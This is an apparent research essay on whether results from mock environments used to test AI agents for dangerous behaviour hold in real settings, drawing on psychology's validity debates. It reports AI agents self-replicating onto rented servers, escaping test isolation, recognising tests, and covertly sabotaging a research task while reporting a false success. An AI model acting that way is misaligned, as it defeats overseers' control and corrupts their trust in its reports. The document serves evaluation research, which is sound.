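# Arguing that results from mock environments hold in real high-stakes settings

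## Why dangerous behavior is tested in mock environments

The companies that build large AI models, along with government institutes and independent research groups, test new models for dangerous behavior before release. Much of this testing concerns agents, models that act over many steps through tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent could in principle break into computers, sabotage research it objects to, or copy itself beyond its developer's reach. Evaluators want to know whether a particular model can do these things, and whether it would. They mostly test this in mock environments, which simulate some or all of the systems, people or consequences. But they want to draw conclusions about the real setting, where actions have their actual consequences. A mock result transfers if it also holds in the real setting, and a transfer argument is the reasoning from the mock result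 to a claim about the real setting.

### Why nobody runs the real test

For example, an agent might copy its own weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, to an outside server. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can then run the model. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that an agent that spreads by itself can't be contained in one place, so someone has to disable every copy.

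The most direct way to test whether an agent would escape is to put it on a live machine with its real weight file, an open internet connection and some motive to leave. If the agent then left, the test would have caused the accident that the evaluators hoped to prevent. The risk is greater because the model usually has not been cleared for release. Its developer does not yet know how it behaves, which is a reason both to test it and to keep it off other people's machines. *Testbed evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that developers must test in settings where models cannot take truly dangerous actions. Such settings are hard to build. In July 2026 models under test at OpenAI got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and Anthropic described a model that acted on the real internet while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation.

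The law is another obstacle, because the outside server belongs to somebody. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, note that another provision covers people who intentionally gain such access and recklessly cause damage. They think a company could be liable under that provision if it switches off a model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks. No court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system is the intruder. The nearest precedent they cite is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. British law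 may cover less. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in a 1990 act, which may not make it an offence to release such a system recklessly.

Evaluators can avoid the legal problem by getting consent. For example, they can rent a server whose owner agrees to let the agent attack it. But that agreement already makes the server partly a mock target.

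### What the mock environments fake

The easiest mock environment to build is a written scenario. The model reads a prompt saying that its developer will replace it tonight and that it can reach an outside server, then writes what it would do, so both the situation and the action are made up. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a weakness of many existing tests, in which a model answers "what would you do" questions outside any situation with consequences.

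An isolated network lets an agent take real actions in artificial surroundings. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, cited security as their reason for having agents copy themselves between containers, walled-off compartments that each behave like a separate computer, on one physical server. Air and colleagues also used two containers, joined by a private network, with the agent in one and a purpose-built website with a security flaw in the other. The agent ran real commands and moved real files, but there were no bystanders it could harm and no defenders who might notice it. Air and colleagues then repeated the exercise on four rented machines on three continents. From a single prompt, a small open model copied itself onto three machines in succession in 2 hours 41 minutes. One run cannot establish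 a success rate, but it shows that the result did not depend on the containers.

In other tests, such as those run with Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, a second model makes up the environment as the test runs. This "auditor" model sets up a scenario and writes the result whenever the model under test issues a command or opens a file. If the model asks for a list of the servers it can reach, for example, the auditor invents one. A "judge" model then scores the transcript. This method makes it easy to simulate almost any setting, from a bank to an AI laboratory, but the environment is only as consistent as the auditor's replies. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) lists the usual faults: contrived events, inconsistencies, and cues that reveal the scenario is a test.

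Some mock environments are replicas of real services. In the benchmark τ-Bench Airline, an agent handles customer service for an airline with simulated customers. The procedures can be close to the real ones, but the customers and money are fake. Errors in the replica look like errors by the agent. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the records of such runs and found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had made the benchmark understate leading agents' reliability by nearly 50 percent.

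### Can it, and would it

A capability test shows whether a model can do something when it tries, while a propensity test shows whether it chooses to do it when it could. Air and colleagues ran a capability test, in which the prompt told the agent to break in and copy the model. GPT-5.4 still refused in 46 of 82 runs. It produced a working copy in 12 of the other 36, which is 33 percent of the runs without a refusal and 15 percent of all runs. The higher figure is the better estimate of ability, because the refusals are evidence about willingness.

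Romero-Alvarado and colleagues put the difference in mathematical form. For a capability, the standard model of test performance is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

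with A a scaling factor, so that success is likely only while the tendency θ lies between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. An agent that refuses ever to move a weight file is no use to an engineer who needs a backup, and one that moves the file unasked is dangerous. The formula has a practical consequence too. To measure tendencies, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote deliberately easy questions, so that lack of ability would not mask the choice. A capability test needs the reverse, a willing model and a task as hard as the real one. A single test that tries to do both jobs is likely to leave its failures ambiguous.

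Either test can end in "it did" or "it did not", and the four outcomes license quite different conclusions.

Suppose the agent copies the weights when told to. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, treat this as the firmest result available, a lower bound on what the system can do. That is right for the task as set. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, another LessWrong post, describes the opposite asymmetry, in which a model that fails is probably safe but one that succeeds may still not be dangerous. The two views are compatible because the post is about proxy tasks much easier than the real one, and success on an easy task is weak evidence of success on a hard one.

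If an agent tries a task and fails, evaluators can't treat the result as an upper bound on its abilities, because better tools or prompts might have let it succeed. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5 percent of one class of software flaws in its first published test. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent with several attempts.

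Barnett and Thiergart hold that a mock environment where an agent could copy its weights without being asked can demonstrate misalignment, but never its absence. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about their own positive findings. In one of their simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as a research agent on a fictional project to which it had objected. It secretly replaced a key input with zeros and reported a successful run, and it intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs. They write that how much this should change anyone's view of deployment depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise and whether the model behaves the same way in an audit as outside one. Their more cautious position seems better, because the transcript proves only that the model will act this way under some conditions, and a claim about its propensities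 needs to specify those conditions.

The agent that had its chance and left the weights alone gives the hardest result to read. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much such a clean record is worth. Compare two hypotheses: that the model does harm at a rate p per trial, and that it does so at half that rate. A run of n harmless trials multiplies the odds on the worse hypothesis by

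[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

With 520 trials and p at 1 in 100, the factor is 0.07, which is strong evidence for the safer hypothesis. At 1 in 1,000 it is 0.77. At 1 in 100,000 it is 0.997, and halving the odds would take about 139,000 clean trials, whereas Air and colleagues ran a little over 1,000 experiments in their whole campaign. So a clean record can be good evidence about common misbehavior but nearly worthless as evidence about rare misbehavior. Even this calculation holds only if the trials resemble deployment.

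### The transfer argument

That last assumption needs unpacking. Written out, an argument from a mock result to the real setting runs roughly as follows:

1. *Same task.* The mock task calls on the same abilities and choices as the real act.
2. *Harmless differences.* The remaining differences between the mock environment and the real setting do not matter, or they err in a known direction.
3. *Same conduct.* The model acts alike whether or not it takes the setting to be real.
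4. *Representative conditions.* The tested conditions stand for those that will arise.
5. Therefore, what the model did in the mock environment indicates what it can or would do in the real setting.

If a model passes a capability test, applying the result to a real setting mostly requires assuming that the task is the same there and that the remaining differences are harmless. If the model fails, applying the result also requires assuming that the model would behave the same way in both settings, because it may have held back during the test. Claims about propensity require all four assumptions.

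A mock task can fail to test the intended skill in ways that are easy to miss. Air and colleagues could not have Claude or GPT models copy their own weights, which sit on their developers' servers, so those agents copied the weights of Qwen, an open model, from the machine they were working on. In a minority of successful runs, most often with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent skipped the transfer and downloaded Qwen from a public website. This shortcut is sensible, but it would not work for an unreleased model. Such a run shows that the agent can break in and set up a model, but not whether it can get a guarded file out.

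In the same experiment, each target had one easy flaw and no layers of defense, so the success rates are probably too high for a well-defended server. The effect of other differences is harder to predict. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, made Petri audits more lifelike and compared the results. Scores for concerning behavior rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. The realistic audits were subtler and more gradual. Sonnet went along with harm embedded in routine work that it had refused when the request was blunt. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in stark situations that the realistic audits no longer produced. An evaluator who knew only that the original audits were artificial could not have predicted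 whether their scores were too high or too low. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, varied the background material they gave the auditor and also concluded that measured rates are highly sensitive to such choices.

A model may recognize that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. This evaluation awareness casts doubt on the premise that the model behaves the same way in mock environments as in real high-stakes settings. Checking the premise directly would require data on the model in deployment, and *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that nobody can get those data without first deploying the model.

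Lynch and colleagues found their sabotage scenario by searching for failures, and refined it mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that a low rate in another model may only mean that nobody had found the version of the scenario that would trigger sabotage. Their rates apply to that scenario and give little indication of how often an agent in ordinary use would encounter anything like it.

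### How the existing evidence rates

Researchers in other fields would call most of these worries questions of external validity, the degree to which a finding holds outside the study that produced it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual textbook definition, which is whether a causal relationship holds across different people, settings, treatments and outcomes.

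Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, applied the idea to 19 studies of behavior that could let an AI system escape human control. The studies covered eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Because some studies addressed more than one property, there were 25 pairings of study and property. Three members of the team separately rated each pairing "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on three kinds of validity, and the majority rating was used. Construct validity is whether the test measures the property it names, content validity is whether it covers the whole of that property, and external validity is whether the finding generalizes to real use.

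Seven of the 25 pairings were rated "reasonable" on construct validity, but none were on external validity, where 24 were rated "caution" and one "insufficient". Only 2 of the 75 individual ratings for external validity were "reasonable", so this result does not depend on a few close votes. But because nearly every pairing got the middle rating, the external validity ratings cannot be used to tell a fairly good mock environment from a fairly poor one. The raters also had partial access to the same AI-generated critiques, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

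The review drew on two studies of self-copying. Pan and colleagues reported success, while RepliBench, a 2025 suite of separate sub-tasks, suggested that models still fell short. Uuk and colleagues rated the property "speculative" because these results conflict. Their search ended in August 2025, before Air and colleagues combined the break-in and the copying in one task, so the entry is out of date on capability. The newer experiment provides no evidence on whether an agent would do this unasked.

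Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible research may be unable to achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties. They read the low ratings as reflecting a limit on what evidence researchers can feasibly gather, not as a sign that the capability is absent. This interpretation is an argument that their ratings could not establish. Studies could safely meet several of their criteria for "reasonable" by testing more than one family of models, varying the prompts, and checking whether evaluation awareness affected the result. Such studies would score better, but they still would not test the case at issue, in which an agent has a real opportunity to put its own weights on a stranger's server.

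## What psychology means by ecological validity and realism

Psychologists faced the problem of transfer long before AI evaluators did. They also observe behavior in settings they have built and want to draw conclusions about other settings. They usually use the term "ecological validity" to mean how well a study's setting represents everyday conditions, but the term originally had a narrower and more exact meaning.

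### Cues and situations

Egon Brunswik, who studied perception, coined the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s. People know the objects around them only through cues, such as the size of an image on the retina, and some cues are more reliable than others. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) explains that Brunswik used the term for the correlation between a cue and the property it indicates. A banana's color has high ecological validity as a cue to its ripeness, while a sticker on the banana has almost none, because ripe and unripe bananas are about equally likely to carry one.

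In this sense, ecological validity is a number that applies to a particular environment. In a shop that dyed its bananas yellow, for example, color would not predict ripeness. An evaluator can likewise treat a mock result as a cue to what a model does in the real setting. Anyone who can observe both can measure how closely they correlate.

Brunswik used a separate term, representative design, for planning experiments so that they sample situations as carefully as psychologists already tried to sample subjects from the population they wanted to describe. Researchers would first specify the conditions to which a finding should apply, then show how the experiment represents them, including how they occur together. Many experiments vary each factor independently, but outside the laboratory factors often come in clusters, and an experiment that separates them tests combinations that seldom occur.

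Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a company's coding agent gets around a blocked permission. Under representative design, the evaluator would list the jobs the company gives the agent and draw test tasks from that list. If the longest jobs also tend to have the broadest access, the test should keep that pattern. A transfer argument needs this kind of sampling to support its premise that the test conditions are representative. Lynch and colleagues instead searched for a scenario that would bring out sabotage.

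Later psychologists used "ecological validity" much more loosely. Holleman and colleagues found that writers applied it to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, methods and even theories, mostly without defining it. Urie Bronfenbrenner, a psychologist who studied children, did define it, as the extent to which the environment that subjects experience has the properties the investigator thinks it has. By that standard, a laboratory is well suited to studying how children react to a strange room but poorly suited to studying how they behave at home. *Mapping ecological paradigms in educational psychology* (2026) found that ten of the studies it reviewed, or 14 percent, still used "ecological" mainly to mean relevant to the real world.

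Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, complained that this usage confused ecological validity with representative design and deprived the original term of its meaning. He also objected to the phrase "real world": "There is, of course, no such thing as a 'real-world.'" He argued that nobody had specified its properties, so nobody could say whether a result would generalize to it.

Holleman and colleagues trace this objection to a dispute between Edward Thorndike and Wesley Mills. In the late 19th century, Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pushing a latch, and timed how quickly they learned to get out. Mills replied that cats in small enclosures can't be expected to act naturally. Thorndike answered that Mills had called the situations unnatural without naming anything in them that made them unfit for the purpose. Holleman and colleagues side with Thorndike, and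 want researchers to specify the context they mean. A study of where people look while baking a cake together is evidence about cake-baking, and researchers need further studies to learn whether people look around in the same way in a waiting room.

"Real-world deployment" of AI is just as vague. It covers both a chatbot that helps a student with algebra and an agent with administrator rights on a hospital's network, and a mock environment can closely resemble one but not the other. A critic who calls a test unrealistic therefore has to say which real setting they mean and which difference matters.

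### Two kinds of realism

In a 1968 handbook chapter, the social psychologists Elliot Aronson and J. Merrill Carlsmith distinguished two senses in which an experiment can be realistic. Mundane realism is the extent to which the experiment resembles situations people meet outside the laboratory. Experimental realism is the extent to which subjects find the situation convincing and take it seriously. An experiment can have either without the other. A typing task in a mock office may look exactly like work, while the students doing it think only about their course credit. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, by contrast, a scientist told volunteers to give electric shocks to a stranger who made mistakes in a memory test. Few people meet such a situation, but many volunteers sweated, trembled and argued.

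A test of an AI agent has mundane realism if its file names, emails and error messages look like those in a real company. Experimental realism is harder to define, because nobody can tell from a model's output whether it takes anything seriously in the way a frightened volunteer does. The practical counterpart is the premise of same conduct, which is that the model acts as it would if it treated the consequences as real. More lifelike files can make this more likely by removing clues that the setting is a test, but they can't guarantee it, since a single wrong detail may reveal the test.

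### Mook's defense of artificial experiments

In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook argued that critics often condemn an experiment for failing to generalize when its authors never meant it to. An artificial study can show that something can happen, even if it rarely does. It can also test a theory by checking its predictions about what will happen in the laboratory. When a researcher does want to generalize, the artificial setting may strengthen the case, because the effect appeared under conditions that should have worked against it.

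One of Mook's examples was Harry Harlow's research on infant monkeys. According to a leading theory of the time, infants become attached to whatever feeds them, so the monkeys should have preferred a bare wire dummy that gave milk to a dummy covered in soft cloth that didn't. They clung to the cloth dummy instead. This result counted against the theory, even though no wild monkey has a mother like either dummy.

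Mook's defense applies to some results from mock environments. An agent run by Air and colleagues copied a model onto three rented machines in succession. This showed that such copying can happen, and that claim doesn't depend on the machines being typical. The defense also applies to the covert sabotage that Lynch and colleagues recorded in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refutes the theory that the model's training rules out such conduct in every setting, including simulated ones. It doesn't refute the narrower theory that the model would never do this when it believed the consequences were real.

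The defense does not cover claims about rates. Anyone who uses Gemini's sabotage rate in that simulation to predict its behavior elsewhere is making the kind of generalization that Mook said many experimenters do not make. The defense also does not cover cases where a model behaves well in a mock environment, because they show only that good behavior can happen, which nobody doubted.

Mook's point about added strength applies here only if signs that somebody is watching discourage harm. If they do, a model doing harm despite obvious signs seems more worrying. But a model might instead treat the signs as evidence that nothing is at stake, and behave worse because of them.

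### How often laboratory effects hold in the field

Many claims in psychology are meant to generalize beyond the laboratory, and researchers have checked some of them by comparing laboratory results with field results. In *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999) collected 38 pairs of effects from 21 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Each pair gave an effect's average size in laboratory studies and in field studies. The two sizes correlated at .73, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and Anderson and his colleagues concluded that laboratory results generalize well.

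Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses. After Mitchell set aside one possible outlier, the overall correlation was .71, almost the same as in the earlier study. This correlation resembles Brunswik's original measure, with the laboratory effect as the cue and the field effect as the property. But the agreement varied widely by subfield and by the size of the laboratory effect.

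| Laboratory effects | Correlation with field effects | Share that changed direction in the field |
|---|---|---|
| All | .71 | 14% |
| Industrial and organizational psychology | .89 | 2.8% |
| Social psychology | .53 | 26.3% |
| Small effects | .47 | 22.7% |
| Medium effects | .56 | 6.1% |
| Large effects | .83 | 2.6% |

Measured by squared correlations, laboratory results account for about 79 percent of the variation in field results in industrial and organizational psychology, the study of behavior at work, but only 28 percent in social psychology. About a quarter of the social psychology effects reversed direction in the field.

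A correlation between laboratory and field effects is also weak evidence that their sizes match. The average difference between paired effects was only .01, but the differences had a standard deviation of .18, and the average effect was itself only .17. Laboratory effects were too large in some pairs and too small in others, and a typical error was about as big as a typical effect. *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science* (2015) covers another set of 203 pairs, all about behavior at work, and reports a larger average effect in the laboratory (.25) than in the field (.14). A mock test of AI could likewise rank models in roughly the right order but give rates that are much too high or too low.

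In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell suggests that workplace research did so much better because its researchers aim for mundane realism and try to bring the field into the laboratory. Social psychologists more often aim for what Mitchell calls psychological realism, in which stimuli that differ from those in real life set off the same thoughts and feelings. Mitchell's comparison can't show evaluators that mundane realism made the difference, because social psychologists also study smaller effects, and in both subfields small effects transferred less well than larger ones. Effect size doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since even among small effects the correlation was .53 for workplace research and .30 for social psychology, though the margins of error overlap. In leadership research, meta-analyses by social psychologists had the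 higher correlation, at .93 across 7 pairs, compared with .63 across 10 pairs in those by workplace psychologists.

Two features of the data make the overall figure a poor guide to dangerous behavior in AI. First, Mitchell defined the field broadly enough to include any more realistic condition, such as real rather than hypothetical offenses in research on forgiveness, so some of the pairs compare one artificial setting with a slightly less artificial one. Second, the pairs cover only topics that researchers could safely study both in the lab and in the field. Nobody has a field study of an AI system stealing its own weights, so evaluators would have to rely on a correlation from milder behavior. Mitchell advises judging external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting", and by that standard a good match for one behavior is weak evidence of a match for another.

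### Real and imagined stakes

Evaluators especially want to know whether behavior changes when the stakes become real. Psychologists have tested this directly by asking some people to imagine facing a moral choice and having others actually make the same choice.

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) had 20 subjects choose between keeping money and reducing another person's pain. Each subject received a £20 note and played 20 rounds. In each round, the subject could pay up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to the other person, and paying the full £1 canceled it. A random multiplier of up to ten would apply to the money left at the end, so a subject who kept everything could receive up to £200. Subjects met the other person beforehand, felt a mild sample shock themselves, and watched the person's hand react on what they believed was live video. The other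 person was working for the experimenters, and the video was a recording.

Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. On average they said they would keep £1.53, and only 7 percent said they would keep anything. The people who faced the choice kept £12.52 on average, and every one kept something. FeldmanHall and colleagues also asked 88 others to predict the difference, and 74 percent expected people to be kinder when the shocks were real.

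A second experiment suggests that this difference came from the imaginary task's lack of detail rather than from the real stakes. FeldmanHall and colleagues wrote three richer versions of the imaginary task. One was a longer description. In another, subjects worked through all 20 rounds on a computer. In the richest version, they also met the other person and felt the sample shock, but they knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. Subjects kept more money with each step up in detail, and the amount kept in the richest version did not differ detectably from the amount kept in the real task. The richest version had only 15 subjects. If their answers varied about as much as those in the real task, the experiment could have missed a difference of around £3, but not one of £11.

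So most of the original gap arose because the description gave so little detail. The short version also asked for a single overall decision, while the real task required twenty small ones, and people may find it easier to keep 60 pence at a time than to say they would let a stranger suffer for money. This is fairly encouraging for anyone who builds mock environments, because subjects in the most detailed version behaved much like people who believed the stakes were real, even though they knew nothing was at stake.

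Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it toward one. In the experiment, 192 students came one at a time into a room with two cages wired to a shock machine. In 20 seconds a painful shock would go to a cage of five mice, unless the student pressed a button to send it to a cage of one. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students only read about the choice, and 34 percent of them said they would leave the button alone. Among the students who faced the choice in the room, 16 percent left it alone.

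All the students had also answered ten traditional trolley-style dilemmas. Their answers predicted what they said about the imaginary mice but did not detectably predict what they did about the real ones, although the answers did predict how uncomfortable the students felt and how much they doubted their decision. Each extra point on the dilemma scale multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 in the imaginary case and by 1.35 in the real one. Given the uncertainty in both estimates, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for actual behavior, but the result is compatible with either no link to real behavior or a modest one.

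The conclusion drew objections. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, pointed out that they had made such comparisons earlier. Bialek (2019) disputed that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little. A much larger experiment has since partly supported the critics. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* describes two studies in which 794 people decided whether to let two volunteers receive a painful shock, this time a real one, or to shock a third volunteer instead. Answers to the traditional dilemmas moderately predicted what people did, though Bostyn describes the connection as "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

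The participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third of them switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly, and Bostyn reports that the first decision didn't help predict the second. If one real choice doesn't predict the next a few minutes later, a questionnaire answered two weeks earlier could hardly predict it well. So part of the apparent gap between the written answers and the real choices comes from variation in the choices themselves.

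### What Milgram's subjects believed

All but the last of these experiments relied on deception, so the "real" condition was a mock environment that subjects were supposed to believe in, but didn't always. Bostyn and colleagues asked their students how sure they had been that the mice would get no shock, and the average answer was 55 percent. The students answered at a debriefing where they also learned the truth, so hindsight may have raised that figure. Only 12 said they had been completely certain, and the results did not depend on how skeptical a student was.

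Belief seemed to matter in Milgram's experiments. His assistant, Taketo Murata, compared the shock levels subjects reached with whether they had believed that the stranger was in pain, but Milgram never published the analysis. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues recovered it from the archive and reported it in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020). In 18 of 23 variations of the experiment, subjects who fully believed that they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. If belief made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in a hundred times.

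On this reading, Milgram's obedience rates were high partly because some people suspected that nobody was being hurt and so kept pressing the switches. Perry told PsyPost, in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), that textbook writers should significantly revise their accounts.

One weakness of this reading is that nobody assigned the subjects to believe or to doubt. Murata's analysis relied on what they reported, and people who had just given a stranger the strongest shock had a reason to say they never thought it was real. FeldmanHall and colleagues had the same problem. They excluded four people who expressed serious doubts, and found no significant link between doubt among the rest and the money they kept. Even so, the 15 firmest believers kept £11.75 on average, which implies about £14.80 for the other five. Five people are too few to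 support a conclusion, but the difference is in the same direction as Milgram's.

In the human experiments, whether people behave better or worse when a situation is real seems to depend on what the artificial version leaves out. Subjects in the pain-for-money task acted more selfishly for real than readers of a short description said they would. A written scenario leaves out the temptation of actual cash, so readers can state good intentions without giving anything up. Milgram's subjects apparently did less harm the more real they took the situation to be. A subject who sees through the shock machine believes that obeying hurts no one. An evaluator who suspects that a model has seen through a test therefore can't assume that the test overstates the danger or that it understates it. The evaluator has to ask what the model would gain or avoid in the real setting but not in the mock one.

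### Whether a model's answers represent an agent's actions

Questionnaires are the AI tests most like the short written description in the pain-for-money experiment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such tests are the usual way of assessing a model's values and that they can't support claims about agents. In a typical item, the model reads that it is a babysitter and chooses between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. The designers add up the answers to get a score for safety, ethics or trustworthiness.

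Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say that inferring a deployed agent's behavior from that score requires two assumptions. The first is that the model's answers predict its behavior inside a scaffold, the software that turns a language model into an agent by feeding it information, carrying out its commands and storing its notes. The second is that behavior in one real situation predicts behavior in another. They focus on the first and give four differences between a model answering a question and an agent at work.

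The inputs differ because a questionnaire states the important facts, while an agent has to find them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate this with a model about to be replaced by a successor. The questionnaire tells the model in a few sentences that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. In the agent's version, the same news appears in a cheerful office email about an upgrade, alongside a fire safety policy and chat messages about lunch, and nobody mentions copying or asks the model a question.

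The outputs also differ. The questionnaire allows a yes or a no, while the agent can type any command and may reach a harmful result through steps that each look harmless. An agent also gets feedback and adjusts over many steps, whereas a questionnaire usually ends after one reply. The scaffold changes how the model works through a problem by prompting it to plan and giving it a memory.

As Thorndike told Mills, a list of differences is not yet an argument. An argument also needs reasons to think that the differences change the behavior in question, and the reasons that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give vary in strength. Some of their evidence is about ability, such as a simple scaffold that raised a model's success on a number puzzle from about 7 percent to as much as 74 percent. This shows that scaffolds can affect ability, but a claim about propensity needs evidence about what the agent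 chooses to do.

Another argument is that models often change their answers when a question is reworded without any change in meaning, and if a model gives two different answers about the same situation, at least one must be a false prediction. This is a fair objection to relying on a single answer. But an agent's behavior may vary just as much with small details, in which case the different answers could reflect real differences in behavior. The people who reversed their decision about the shocks within minutes had no fixed disposition that they could have misreported.

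Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's best evidence comes from studies that keep the model the same and change only its role. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out when they ran as agents, and Kumar and colleagues found something similar for agents that use a web browser. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model standard training with human feedback, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. These results show that a model that behaves well in conversation may still behave badly as an agent. They don't quite test the claim about questionnaires, since refusing a request is different from predicting what one would do. A direct test would describe a situation to a model, record its answer, and then place an agent built on that model in the same situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young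 acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and that the question remains open.

The human findings support much of their case. People who read a short description were wrong by about £11 out of £20, and most of those who predicted other people's behavior got even the direction wrong. The difference in inputs and outputs also mattered. The error shrank as the description became more detailed and people made a series of choices instead of giving a single answer.

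But the same findings also show that questionnaires can reveal something about behavior. Among people, written answers moderately predicted real choices when the sample was large enough to detect the relationship. In Brunswik's terms, those answers are a cue with low but nonzero ecological validity. In Mitchell's results, large laboratory effects mostly held in the field, while small ones often reversed. This suggests that a model that endorses serious harm under nearly every wording deserves attention, but a difference of a few points between two models probably doesn't.

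Models differ from people in ways that could widen or narrow the gap between what they say they would do and what they do. A person has the same memory, hands and habits when filling in a questionnaire as when acting later, but a model gains new abilities when somebody puts it in a scaffold, so its answers may be an even worse guide to its behavior than a person's. On the other hand, one common explanation of the human gap may not apply to models. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, an earlier study of trolley-type choices, suggests that people in a real dilemma are in a "hot" emotional state that they can't foresee when they consider it coldly. There is no evidence here that models have such a state. A simulated server can also send a text-based agent exactly the same characters as a real one would, whereas an imagined shock never looks or feels like a real shock.

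That last difference matters for mock environments in which agents use tools. Such an environment can supply the messy inputs, free choice of actions, feedback and scaffold, so the four objections to questionnaires mostly do not apply to it. Its results still depend on the second assumption, that behavior carries over from the tested situation to others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young discuss evaluation awareness under that assumption, and a better scaffold does not remove that problem.

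## When success or failure at a mock task shows real capability

The first premise of a transfer argument is that the mock task requires the same abilities as the real act. This is hard to check directly for the acts that worry evaluators most, because those acts are so large. No single test covers an agent escaping from its developer and surviving on the internet, for example, so evaluators divide the act into smaller tasks, test a model on each, and infer from the results whether it could carry out the whole act.

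### Testing self-replication in parts

In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for self-replication capabilities with RepliBench, a benchmark that covers four things an AI system would have to do to spread by itself: obtain its weights, obtain computing power, start a copy of itself there, and keep the copy running. It has 20 families of tasks. In one, the agent has to pass the identity checks that financial services require, and in another it has to buy computing power from a cloud provider. The agents work in controlled environments, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the tasks as simplified versions of the real actions.

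On 11 of the 20 task families, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at starting a copy and keeping it running. AISI still thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in a row without anyone noticing.

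High scores on the parts can go with a very low chance of completing the whole, partly because of how evaluators count successes. Air and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families by a measure called pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

and a score of 50 percent requires a p of only about 7 percent. Suppose that self-replication takes four such steps in a row, and that success at one step doesn't affect the next. An agent that can try every step ten times completes all four with probability 0.5⁴, or about 1 in 16. An agent that gets one attempt at each step completes them with probability 0.067⁴, or about 1 in 50,000. The same scores fit both cases. Which one is closer to the truth depends on the real setting: an agent can usually restart a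 failed download, but a bank that has spotted a forged document may not accept another application.

A suite of separate tasks also leaves out the connections between them. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, created the hacking benchmark *CyScenarioBench* to address this. It found that models often do well at single tasks, such as writing code or analyzing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate risk, but a model that fails in these ways is less dangerous than its scores on single tasks suggest.

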